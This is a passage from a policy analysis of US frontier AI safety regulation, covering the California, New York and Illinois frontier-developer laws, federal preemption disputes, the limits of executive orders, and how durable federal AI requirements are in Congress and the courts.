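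Khanna's bill would also make it a crime to deploy AI that destroys civilian populations, and would punish employees who deploy unauthorized systems or disable technical safeguards. Prosecuting someone after a massacre would do little to prevent it, so the penalties for employees are more useful. Those penalties would need an exception for evaluators who test models without safeguards.

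## State AI laws and federal preemption

California, New York and Illinois have passed safety laws for frontier developers, so any federal law would have to replace those laws or build on them. When federal law displaces state law, this is called preemption. A federal law can act as a ceiling, which stops states from setting stricter rules, or as a floor, which sets a minimum and lets states go further.

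### The three state laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on September 29, 2025 (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). It was the first state law written specifically for frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Newsom justified it partly by the lack of a federal framework. New York's RAISE Act followed in December 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version on March 27, 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026.

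| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Who must comply | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties fall on those with over $500 million in annual revenue | Same thresholds as California | Frontier developers, with most duties on large ones |
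| What they publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | A safety framework, and reports on their models | A safety framework, a report with each new model, and audit results |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and attorney general |
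| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |

The laws resemble each other because New York and Illinois borrowed from California. The New York legislature first passed a tougher bill, which would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Lawmakers then replaced much of its text with language from California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. They also agreed to cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, according to the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

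These fines are small for a company with over $500 million in revenue, so the laws probably influence companies more through publicity and the risk of a lawsuit by a state attorney general. New York's law creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write rules, so the state can make the duties more specific without passing another law.

Illinois went furthest by requiring an outside auditor. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls this the country's first such requirement. Companies have until 2028 to prepare. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) advises them to consider how to combine their work on all three laws. California and Illinois also protect employees who report dangers.

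Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, since developers offer the same models everywhere. That is largely right about published frameworks, because a company can't sensibly have different policies on biological weapons for different states. But the standard is not strong. In California, a stolen model or a loss of control counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face would probably not have qualified on that ground. The FRONTIER Act drops the injury requirement, so on this point the federal bill is stricter than the law it would replace.

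### Attempts to displace state law

In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into the budget bill that later became the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The original text, quoted in Hung (2026), would have barred states from enforcing any law "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems", and it set no federal rules in their place. State lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans opposed the moratorium, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. California, New York and Illinois enacted their frontier AI laws after that vote.

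President Trump then tried to act without Congress. In Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025, he told the Attorney General to form an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, mainly funds left over after network construction. Trump also asked White House officials to recommend a law preempting state rules, which led to the March 2026 framework.

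The order did not stop New York, where Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later. It may have had more effect in Colorado, which had passed an AI law in 2024 to prevent discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans and housing. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued over the Colorado law. On May 14, 2026, before any court ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notifying people. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the replacement removed important safety and testing requirements.

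The lawsuits weren't the only reason for the change, though the administration could call it a success. Polis had reservations about the law when he signed it, and the legislature had already delayed it once. The law also dealt with discrimination, so Colorado's retreat is weak evidence of whether a frontier safety law would survive a similar suit.

On July 1, 2026, the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement that the order had requested. The proposed statement treats a law like Colorado's as preempted to the extent that it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. Under the order's theory, a state forces a company to deceive consumers if it makes the company alter a model's truthful answers. Even if a court accepted this theory, it would hardly affect SB 53, which requires companies to publish documents rather than change their models' answers. The statement was still a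 proposal in late November.

The White House had a clearer success against Utah's HB 286, a frontier safety bill by Republican Representative Doug Fiefia. The bill would have required safety plans, set a 15-day deadline for incident reports and given whistleblowers a right to sue. On February 12 a White House office called it "unfixable" in a letter to the state Senate's majority leader. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia has since beaten a sitting state senator in a primary and plans to bring the bill back.

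By late November, no court had ruled on whether the order or the FTC's theory could displace a state AI law.

### Why an executive order can't preempt a state law

Under the Supremacy Clause, the Constitution, federal laws made under it, and treaties override state law. An executive order is none of these, so the president needs authority from Congress or the Constitution to override state law with one, just as he does for orders aimed at companies. No statute lets him cancel state safety rules for AI.

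The Supreme Court applied this principle in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). An international court had ruled that the United States must reconsider the convictions of 51 Mexican citizens, including José Medellín, who was on death row in Texas. President George W. Bush issued a memorandum telling state courts to comply, but Texas law didn't allow Medellín another appeal. The Supreme Court held that the memorandum could not override the Texas rule, even though Bush was trying to keep a treaty commitment.

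A president has more power to override state law when he makes an agreement with another country. In 2003 the Supreme Court struck down a California law on Holocaust-era insurance because it interfered with agreements that President Clinton had made with European governments. If President Trump signed an agreement with China on AI testing, he might be able to use it to challenge a conflicting state law. Executive Order 14365 is a much weaker basis for such a challenge because it is an instruction to his own officials.

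Federal agencies can preempt state law by regulation, but only with authority from Congress. A policy statement only announces how an agency reads the law, and a judge can disagree. A valid FTC rule can override a state law that conflicts with it, so EPIC's argument in its comments that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law is too broad if it means the agency could never do so. But the FTC hasn't issued a rule on state AI laws, and the FTC Act's general ban on deception is a poor basis for overriding a state requirement to report accidents.

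To block a state AI law, the Justice Department has to persuade a court that the law violates the Constitution or an existing federal statute. One argument is that the law burdens interstate commerce, but the Supreme Court weakened that argument in 2023, when it let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens even though nearly all the pork sold there comes from other states. Another argument is that forced disclosures violate companies' freedom of speech. This is more promising, but courts are usually more willing to accept a duty to disclose facts about a product than a duty to express an opinion.

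The funding condition has a similar weakness. Congress created the broadband program in 2021 and did not base eligibility on a state's AI laws. A state that lost money could argue that the president had added his own condition. Some states may still comply, since a lawsuit takes years and their legislatures have to write budgets now.

### The preemption clauses in the bills

Congress can do what the president can't. Four proposals show how much the wording matters.

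| Proposal | State rules it would block | What happens to a stricter state rule |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | Rules "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model | Blocked for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July bill, section 9(b) | "New substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting | Blocked with no end date |
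| FRONTIER Act, November outline | Only rules weaker than the federal ones | Stays in force |
| Anthropic's October draft, as reported | Rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting | Blocked |

The June draft would have affected much more than frontier safety. A document from Lori Trahan's office, described by Roll Call, listed among the affected laws a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another California law on watermarking AI content. It said the three frontier laws would be "federalized" but did not explain how this differed from preemption. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but "net-negative as written" because of its preemption. In a June 16 letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that technology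 companies would use the preemption clause in court against other state laws.

The sponsors responded by narrowing the clause to the subjects the federal bill regulates. Section 9 of the July bill expressly preserves four kinds of state rule: general laws that don't target AI developers, rules for businesses and people who use AI, protections for children, and rules on what state governments buy. Rep. Lori Trahan's office says in its summary that the clause targets laws like the three state frontier statutes.

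The text from the U.S. House of Representatives says states may not "adopt or enforce" a law that imposes "new" obligations, but it is unclear what "new" means. If it means any obligation that comes from a state, SB 53's disclosure duties would become unenforceable. If it means obligations created after the federal law takes effect, all three existing laws would survive. Trahan's summary and the word "enforce" support the first reading, but a state attorney general could fairly argue for the second. Congress should name the state laws it wants to displace.

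On the first reading, California could also lose the power to enforce its framework requirement before the federal one began. Section 9 has no delayed start date, but large developers would have a year from enactment to publish a federal framework. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping each state duty in force until the corresponding federal duty applies.

The clause also covers more companies than the rest of the bill. Section 9 defines a developer as anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, except companies that only deploy one. Its rule on incident reports covers the theft of weights from AI models of any size. If someone stole a biological model trained with 10^24 operations, its developer would not have to report the theft under the FRONTIER Act, because the federal threshold is 10^26 operations. Section 9(b) would also stop a state from requiring a report. Limiting section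 9 to developers with federal duties would close this gap.

In other respects, the clause leaves states more room than its critics suggest. Whistleblower protection isn't one of the three blocked subjects, so the California and Illinois protections would probably survive. The clause also doesn't clearly block a state from ordering a company to guard its model weights more carefully, although the state couldn't require an audit to check whether the company had done so. Companies would argue that such an order conflicts with the federal scheme, and a court would have to decide.

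Trahan's November outline would avoid most of these problems by letting stronger state laws stand. But Jay Obernolte's office presents the July bill's "uniform national standard" as one of its main benefits.

### A state that wants more audits

Suppose Congress required large developers to have an outside audit every two years, starting in December 2028, while Illinois still required one every December. Each audit costs $5 million. In January 2029, a developer quietly stops following the part of its framework that protects model weights.

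| | Federal ceiling | Federal floor |
|---|---|---|
| Audits from 2028 to 2031 | Two | Four if the Illinois audits satisfy both laws, six if the company needs separate ones |
| Total cost | $10 million | $20 million or $30 million |
| First audit after the lapse | December 2030, 23 months later | December 2029, 11 months later |
| If the company skips the 2029 audit | Illinois can do nothing about it | Illinois can enforce its law |

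Under the federal floor, an auditor could find the lapse a year sooner for an extra $10 million over four years. That seems worth the money when someone might try to steal a frontier model. The possible third $10 million would add very little, so a federal law should accept a state audit that checks the same things. Similarly, California's Office of Emergency Services can already let developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's, if the federal rule is at least as strict.

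The July version of the FRONTIER Act requires a yearly audit, so at first preemption wouldn't make audits less frequent in Illinois. The bill's ceiling on state requirements would matter when a state wanted to require something the bill doesn't. For example, the bill requires a licensed assessor only for very large developers, so a state couldn't require one for a company with $4 billion in revenue.

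A federal floor can be hard to apply because someone has to decide which law is more protective. A 24-hour reporting deadline is clearly stricter than a 72-hour one if both cover the same incidents, but a state might set the 24-hour deadline only for incidents in which someone was hurt, while the federal 72-hour rule also covered near misses. The sensible approach is to compare individual requirements and apply both where a company can comply with both. Federal medical privacy rules have worked roughly this way for more than 20 years, leaving stricter state protections in place.

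### The case for one national rule

Companies object to following a different set of rules in every state. Matt Schruers, who runs the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, raised this objection at a December 1 debate, Keith reported. He said states might define AI products differently, and that inconsistent rules are hardest on small businesses. His main example was online child safety, where some laws require age checks while restricting the data a company needs to perform them.

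That conflict is real, but it does not arise between the frontier laws, which apply mostly to very large companies and ask for similar things. Where they differ, a company can usually comply with all of them by meeting the strictest version, for example by reporting every serious incident within 24 hours.

Other arguments for a national rule on frontier models are stronger. The federal government has classified information about foreign hackers and weapons that state emergency offices lack. Reports on newly discovered jailbreaks are also sensitive, and sending them to a dozen state agencies would make them easier to steal. And Illinois's audits affect the models people in Texas use, though Texans can't vote in Illinois. Congress could address the first two concerns by creating one secure federal channel for reports and sharing them with states that can protect them. The third is a fair reason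 for Congress to set national rules, but a weak one for blocking state rules without replacing them.

CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), which notes that the figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

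Those assumptions have to be large. The federal government collects roughly 17 cents in tax for each dollar the economy produces. At that rate, the extra output needed is:

$561 billion ÷ 0.17 ≈ $3.3 trillion

The American economy should produce about $370 trillion over the decade, so preemption would have to make it almost 1 percent larger on average to yield the revenue CCIA estimated. State laws would have to slow AI adoption considerably, businesses would have to adopt AI faster once the laws were gone, and the faster adoption would have to make them much more productive. Each step is possible, but if each had only half the effect CCIA assumed, the extra revenue would fall to an eighth of the estimate, or about $70 billion.

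The $600 billion estimate also covers all state AI laws. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, and very few of them dealt with frontier safety. A hospital or bank that adopts AI has no obligations under SB 53, so blocking that law would do little to speed up adoption. A federal law with its own audits and reports would also impose many of the same costs. The estimate is therefore a poor argument for section 9(b), even if it is a good one against a broad state law on automated decisions.

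### The case for state authority

The best argument for letting states regulate frontier AI is that they have acted and Congress hasn't. Fiefia called states "laboratories of democracy" at the December debate, and their frontier AI laws support that description. Illinois could copy what California had done and add audits, and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act then drew on state law.

States can also respond when technology changes. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which opposed the June draft, said the draft would turn a floor into a ceiling and stop states from dealing with new harms. This objection is stronger against the July bill's permanent preemption clause than against the June draft's three-year one. The July bill matches or exceeds current state law in several ways, so a ceiling might do the public little harm in its first year. By the fifth year, the law might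 be outdated and Congress might not have updated it, but states would still be unable to improve on it.

Fiefia did accept that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. The three state laws and his own bill address those risks, so his position supports a strong federal law on frontier models more than it might seem. Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, took a similar view. He wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve any direct conflicts under the ordinary rules.

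A floor suits this approach well. If Congress writes a strong law, few states will have much reason to go beyond it, and companies will get most of the uniformity they want. If the law is weak or officials stop enforcing it, states can still protect their residents. Companies would have less certainty than under a ceiling, but they would have a reason to support a strong federal standard, since it would make additional state rules less likely.

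Lau and colleagues suggest that states may move faster than Congress. Democrats won six more governorships in November, for a total of 30, and New York's law takes effect on January 1, two days before the new Congress meets. Neither Butler nor Fiefia expected a comprehensive federal law within a year.

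## What makes a federal requirement last

Most federal instruments on frontier AI have been short-lived, voluntary or too recent to judge. The table covers those that took effect or that officials announced, and counts the days up to December 4, 2026.

| Instrument | Start | End | Days in force | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First White House voluntary commitments | July 21, 2023 | None | 1,232 | Nobody has formally ended them |
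| Biden's order 14110 | October 30, 2023 | January 20, 2025 | 448 | President Trump revoked it |
| Cloud customer rule | Proposed January 29, 2024 | Never began | 0 | Biden's officials never made it final |
| Budget office memorandum M-24-10 | March 28, 2024 | April 3, 2025 | 371 | Trump's budget office replaced it |
| First CAISI testing agreements | August 29, 2024 | None | 827 | Continue on renegotiated terms |
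| BIS reporting rule | Proposed September 9, 2024 | Never began | 0 | Commerce abandoned it |
| Diffusion rule, including its control on model weights | January 15, 2025 | November 19, 2026 | 673 on paper | BIS repealed it |
| Section 1513 of the defense act | December 18, 2025 | None | 351 | Continues, but contractors have no duties yet |
| Trump's order on model testing | June 2, 2026 | None | 185 | Continues |
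| Fable 5 order | June 12, 2026 | June 30, 2026 | 18 | Commerce withdrew it |
| White House Accord | September 29, 2026 | None | 66 | Continues |

The two longest-running arrangements are voluntary, while the order that forced a developer to withdraw its models lasted 18 days. How long a requirement was formally in effect can also be misleading, since BIS never enforced the control on model weights.

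### How often presidents undo executive orders

Most executive orders survive. *Executive action that lasts*, a study of nearly 6,500 orders from 1937 to January 2021, found that presidents had revoked about a quarter of them. *Between Two Fires*, a working paper that also counts partial changes, found that presidents later altered half of the orders from 1949 to 2013. They revoked 31 percent, amended 21 percent and superseded 9 percent, with some orders in more than one group.

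In the working paper's main dataset, which starts in 1955 and leaves out ceremonial orders, an order had an average 1.1 percent chance of being revoked in any one year. At that rate, an order would have about a 90 percent chance of lasting ten years (0.989^10 ≈ 0.90).

Recent presidents have been much more aggressive in revoking their predecessors' orders. Biden revoked 42 of Trump's in his first 100 days, a record at the time, according to Lawfare's *Understanding Executive Orders 14148 and 14236*. Trump revoked 91 of Biden's in January and February 2025, 67 of them with the same order that ended Biden's AI order. After a year he had revoked 104 of Biden's 162 orders, or 64 percent, according to The Washington Times (2026). The historical average is therefore a poor guide to whether a controversial order will survive when the White House changes parties.

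The two studies also estimated what makes revocation more or less likely.

| Circumstance | Estimated effect on revocation | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The other party controls Congress | Odds in a given year fall by 86 percent | *Between Two Fires* |
| Public disapproval of the president rises from 28 to 46 percent | Odds in a given year fall by 83 percent | *Between Two Fires* |
| It is a presidential election year | Odds in a given year fall by 56 percent | *Between Two Fires* |
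| The next president comes from the other party | Chance in the next full term rises by about 4.5 percentage points, compared with an average of 11 percent | *Executive action that lasts* |
| The issuing president's party also controlled Congress | Chance in the next full term rises by about 3 points | *Executive action that lasts* |
| The order moves, releases or assigns government property or staff | Chance in the next full term falls by about 6.6 points | *Executive action that lasts* |

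Presidents are less likely to revoke orders when Congress is hostile, perhaps because it can respond with hearings, blocked nominations or a new law. But divided government had no clear effect on amendments, so a president who hesitates to revoke an order may still amend it. These findings are statistical associations, and neither dataset includes the mass revocations of 2025.

How a president makes an order also seems to affect how long it lasts. In *To Revoke or Not Revoke*, Thrower (2017) developed a theory of how an order's features affect its survival. She found that orders last longer when issued during conflict with Congress. In *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy*, she attributes this to these orders' higher quality and broader consensus.

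Biden's AI order faced several conditions that shorten an order's life. His successor came from the other party, had a Republican Congress and strongly disagreed with the order. Republicans already held the House when Biden signed it, which should have helped it last slightly longer, but his successor still revoked it.

The reporting duty was also easy to undo because it depended on officials continuing to demand reports. *Executive action that lasts* contrasts this kind of policy with one whose results are hard to reverse, President Obama's 2015 recall of tracked armored vehicles, grenade launchers and some other military equipment from local police. The police returned the equipment within six months, and the Pentagon scrapped most of it. President Trump revoked Obama's order in 2017, but the study found that this had no practical effect on what the police received.

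The AI Safety Institute had staff, test methods and agreements that the new administration could use, so it was renamed instead of closed. A president who wants AI testing to outlast their term should probably build a secure laboratory and train people to run it. A successor could still leave the laboratory idle, but reopening it would be easier than building a new one.

The June 2026 order has mixed prospects. President Trump signed it while Republicans controlled both houses of Congress, and orders signed when the president's party controls Congress tend to have shorter lives. A new president will also take office on January 20, 2029. Until then, the Democratic Congress may make Trump slightly less likely to revoke the order. But because the program is voluntary, officials can end it in practice without a revocation if they stop asking for models.

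### Undoing a final rule

Commerce ended the Fable 5 order with a letter stating that the June 12 controls "are withdrawn", quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Repealing a final rule normally takes much longer, because the agency has to take public comment again and justify the change.

In 1981 the Reagan administration dropped a rule that required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The Supreme Court held in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) that officials hadn't adequately explained the decision, partly because they had never considered requiring airbags alone. In 1984 the administration issued its own version of the requirement it had tried to drop.

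Agencies can skip public comment if they have "good cause", such as an emergency. A presidential memorandum of April 9, 2025 relied on this exception to repeal certain rules that the administration considered unlawful (Crews, *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026*, 2026). Courts have usually read the exception narrowly, so supporters of an AI rule would have a good chance of reversing a repeal made this way.

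Congress can act faster under the Congressional Review Act. Senators can't filibuster a resolution to overturn a rule if the Senate acts within 60 days of session, which can span several months. If an agency issues a rule late in a session, the next Congress gets a new period to reject it. A new Congress and president arriving in January 2029 probably couldn't use the act against a safety rule that Commerce finished in spring 2028, but they could use it against one finished in October 2028. Congress overturned only one rule under the act before 2017, then 16 in 2017 and 2018.

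The act matters most after a change of president, because presidents rarely sign a resolution against their own agency's rule. It also applies when an agency repeals a rule and when it announces that it won't enforce one, as GAO found in the case of the diffusion rule. Democrats could therefore force a vote on a similar announcement next year, though President Trump could veto the resolution if it passed.

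The diffusion rule also shows the risk of relying on slow repeal procedures, which preserve a rule's text but don't make officials enforce it. BIS doesn't have to take comments on export rules, yet its formal repeal came 555 days after its press release.

### How a law can fail while it is still in force

The TikTok law shows how little a statute can achieve without enforcement. In 2024 Congress required the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or lose access to American app stores and hosting services. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. President Trump then told the Attorney General not to enforce it, and renewed that instruction while he looked for a buyer. Rudalevige (2026) writes in *Swept Away* that Trump had ended the law by fiat.

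Under the TikTok law, an app store could have owed $850 billion in fines, at $5,000 for each of about 170 million American users, but only the Attorney General could sue to collect them. Courts rarely make officials bring an enforcement case, so if Congress expects a president to ignore a law, it needs to let someone else sue. The FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general sue over most violations, but they couldn't license assessors or issue emergency orders.

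A law can also lose the funding for its enforcement. In 2025 Congress nearly halved the maximum funding of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which supervises lenders, without repealing the laws it enforces. The cut was part of a budget bill that needed only a simple majority in the Senate. Even money that Congress approves might not reach an agency. Rudalevige reports that the administration froze or canceled approved spending in 2025, and that its budget director considered the law against doing so unconstitutional.

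An expiry date can have the same effect. The Defense Production Act's main powers lapsed in fall 2025 because Congress didn't renew them in time.

A fixed compute threshold fails more gradually, and in two ways at once. Suppose Congress chooses 10^26 operations because models of that size can carry out a serious cyberattack. Suppose also that better methods halve the compute needed for this ability every year, while the largest training run grows fourfold every year. After three years:

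- compute needed for the ability: 10^26 ÷ 2^3 = 1.25 × 10^25 operations, an eighth of the threshold
- largest training run: 10^26 × 4^3 = 6.4 × 10^27 operations, 64 times the threshold

The law would cover many models well behind the frontier and miss smaller models with the ability that worried Congress. If Commerce raised the threshold, which is the only change the FRONTIER Act would let it make, the law would miss more of these smaller models.

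Developers can also deliberately stay below the threshold by distilling a large model into a smaller one, or by letting a model use more computing power for each answer, which a training threshold doesn't count. A capability test, like the hacking test in the June 2026 order, would catch some of these models, but only after someone had run it.

### Challenges in court

A new rule based on an old statute is the easiest kind of requirement to challenge in court. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the courts' 40-year practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The case arose because the government made herring boat owners pay for the observers who monitored their catch, though the fisheries law didn't clearly say it could. An AI company could bring a similar case if the Commerce Department made it pay for on-site evaluators under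 a law that mentioned only inspections. Judges must still respect a choice that Congress has clearly left to an agency.

These challenges can come years after a rule is issued. In *Corner Post v. Board of Governors* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the usual six-year limit for suing over a rule starts when the rule first harms the company that sues. A start-up founded in 2035 might therefore be able to challenge a rule from 2028.

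Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authority from Congress for a decision of great economic or political importance. In 2022 the Supreme Court used similar reasoning to block a rule, based on a 1970 workplace safety law, that required about 84 million workers to get a Covid vaccine or take weekly tests. A licensing system for AI models would probably fail too if the Commerce Department based it on the Defense Production Act's power to demand information.

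Emergency powers aren't a dependable basis for a federal requirement. States United's *Executive (Dis)Order* reports that courts have invalidated President Trump's new and expanded tariffs. Many of those tariffs relied on the same emergency law as Biden's cloud proposal. The proposal would have had a better chance in court, because checking foreign customers is closer to that law's purpose than taxing imports.

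Congress could avoid most of these problems by stating the duties clearly in a new statute. Companies might still object under the First Amendment if the duties made them give opinions as well as facts. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked a California requirement that online businesses assess and report how their services might expose children to harmful material. The court held that the requirement made companies give opinions on a controversial subject.

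An AI developer could make the same objection to a requirement that it publish its views on catastrophic risk. The government could answer that it wants to prevent thefts and weapons, while California was concerned with what children might see or read. That distinction should help the government, especially in defending requirements to report facts, such as a model's test score or the theft of its weights. Congress could also include a clause that keeps the rest of the law in force if a court strikes down one part.

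Congress used to be able to protect a regulator from the president by creating a commission whose members he could remove only for cause. The Supreme Court largely ended that option on June 29, 2026. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, it held 6–3 that the president can remove FTC commissioners at will, overruling a 1935 precedent. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now remove members of dozens of similar agencies at will too. The same day, the Court upheld removal protection for the Federal Reserve's governors because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI agency wouldn't have.

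The ruling makes little difference to most of the current bills, since they would put the regulator in a department that the president already controls. It matters more for proposals like the independent AI safety agency that Crowell & Moring attributes to Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed. The Court didn't decide whether Congress can still protect lower-ranking officials, who might include the head of a testing center.

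Congress can still control how a commission makes decisions. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or more than a simple majority to act, but warns that such rules could slow an agency or stop it from acting. For AI, Congress could require four votes out of five to weaken a safety standard but let one official issue an emergency order. A minimum-attendance rule is riskier because a president who opposed regulation could fire members until too few remained for the commission to act.

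### The votes after the 2026 elections

Democrats will control both houses from January 3, 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They will still need four Republican senators to end a filibuster, and up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override a veto. The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026) lists three undecided House seats, one subject to a recount in Minnesota and two to runoffs in Louisiana on December 12. If Democrats won all three, they would have 262 seats, 28 fewer than they need to override a veto.

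They could plausibly find four Republican senators. John Thune and Ted Cruz have negotiated over a duty of care, and Josh Hawley has sponsored mandatory testing. In the House, the FRONTIER Act had 11 cosponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring. Lau and colleagues report that more than two dozen members have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, led by Democrats and Republicans. But supporting a caucus or even a bill is much easier for a Republican than voting to override President Trump.

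The main obstacle is therefore getting the president's signature. Shortly before the election he said, "I'll become Mr. Veto", but added that "at some point we'll probably make deals" (NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026)). Democrats could attach AI safety duties to a bill he needs, such as the annual defense act or one of the 12 spending bills. A duty in a spending bill is unlikely to last, because courts generally assume that the bill's conditions expire with the fiscal year unless Congress clearly says otherwise.

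The same voting rules would protect a safety law after it passed. To repeal it, a party with 52 senators would normally need eight votes from the other side. But that party could still cut the regulator's funding with a simple majority through a budget bill, so the law would be more durable if companies' duties under it didn't depend on a well-funded office.

### What should be permanent

Nobody can be confident that AI rules written in 2027 will still make sense in 2037. Supporters of sunset clauses say an expiry date makes Congress look at the evidence again and removes obsolete duties without a long campaign for repeal. An expiry date can also win votes from members who are willing to try a rule but don't want it to be permanent.

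A useful law can expire by accident. The federal program that protected high-risk chemical plants from terrorists lapsed on July 28, 2023, three days after the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it. A senator had blocked a quick vote, and the Senate left for its summer recess. Officials lost the power to inspect more than 3,000 plants, though neither house had decided that the inspections were unnecessary.

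The risk grows with each deadline. If Congress has a 20 percent chance of missing any one of them, a law that needs renewal every five years has only about a 51 percent chance of lasting 20 years without a gap:

0.8^3 ≈ 0.51

This calculation includes three renewals, after years 5, 10 and 15. Congress could get most of the benefit of a sunset clause by requiring a review and guaranteeing a vote on changes, while keeping the safety duties in force if it doesn't act.

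Expiry dates are more useful for powers that officials could abuse. The FRONTIER Act's 90-day limit on emergency orders would make the Commerce Secretary justify a long suspension repeatedly. An expiry date on preemption would return power to the states if Congress let the federal law become outdated.

Compute thresholds should be easier to change than the duties themselves, because a number can become obsolete while the duty to report a stolen model still makes sense. But a hostile administration could exempt every developer by raising the thresholds. Congress could limit the size of each change and require published evidence for it. Letting a threshold at most double each year would prevent a sudden exemption, but the threshold would fall behind if the compute used in training runs grew fourfold a year. A looser limit would let it keep up better but give officials more room to weaken the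 law.

Companies also need warning before a threshold is lowered, since a training run can take months. A lower threshold could apply only to runs that start at least 90 days after Commerce announces it. The new threshold would not cover some dangerous models for a while, so the emergency power should cover them regardless of their size.

An agency that reviews its own rules may be reluctant to contradict the president who appointed its leaders. GAO is more independent because it works for Congress. But its opinion on the diffusion rule came a year after Commerce stopped enforcing the rule, and the repeal took another six months. A review of AI rules would need deadlines for the reviewer to report and for the agency to respond.
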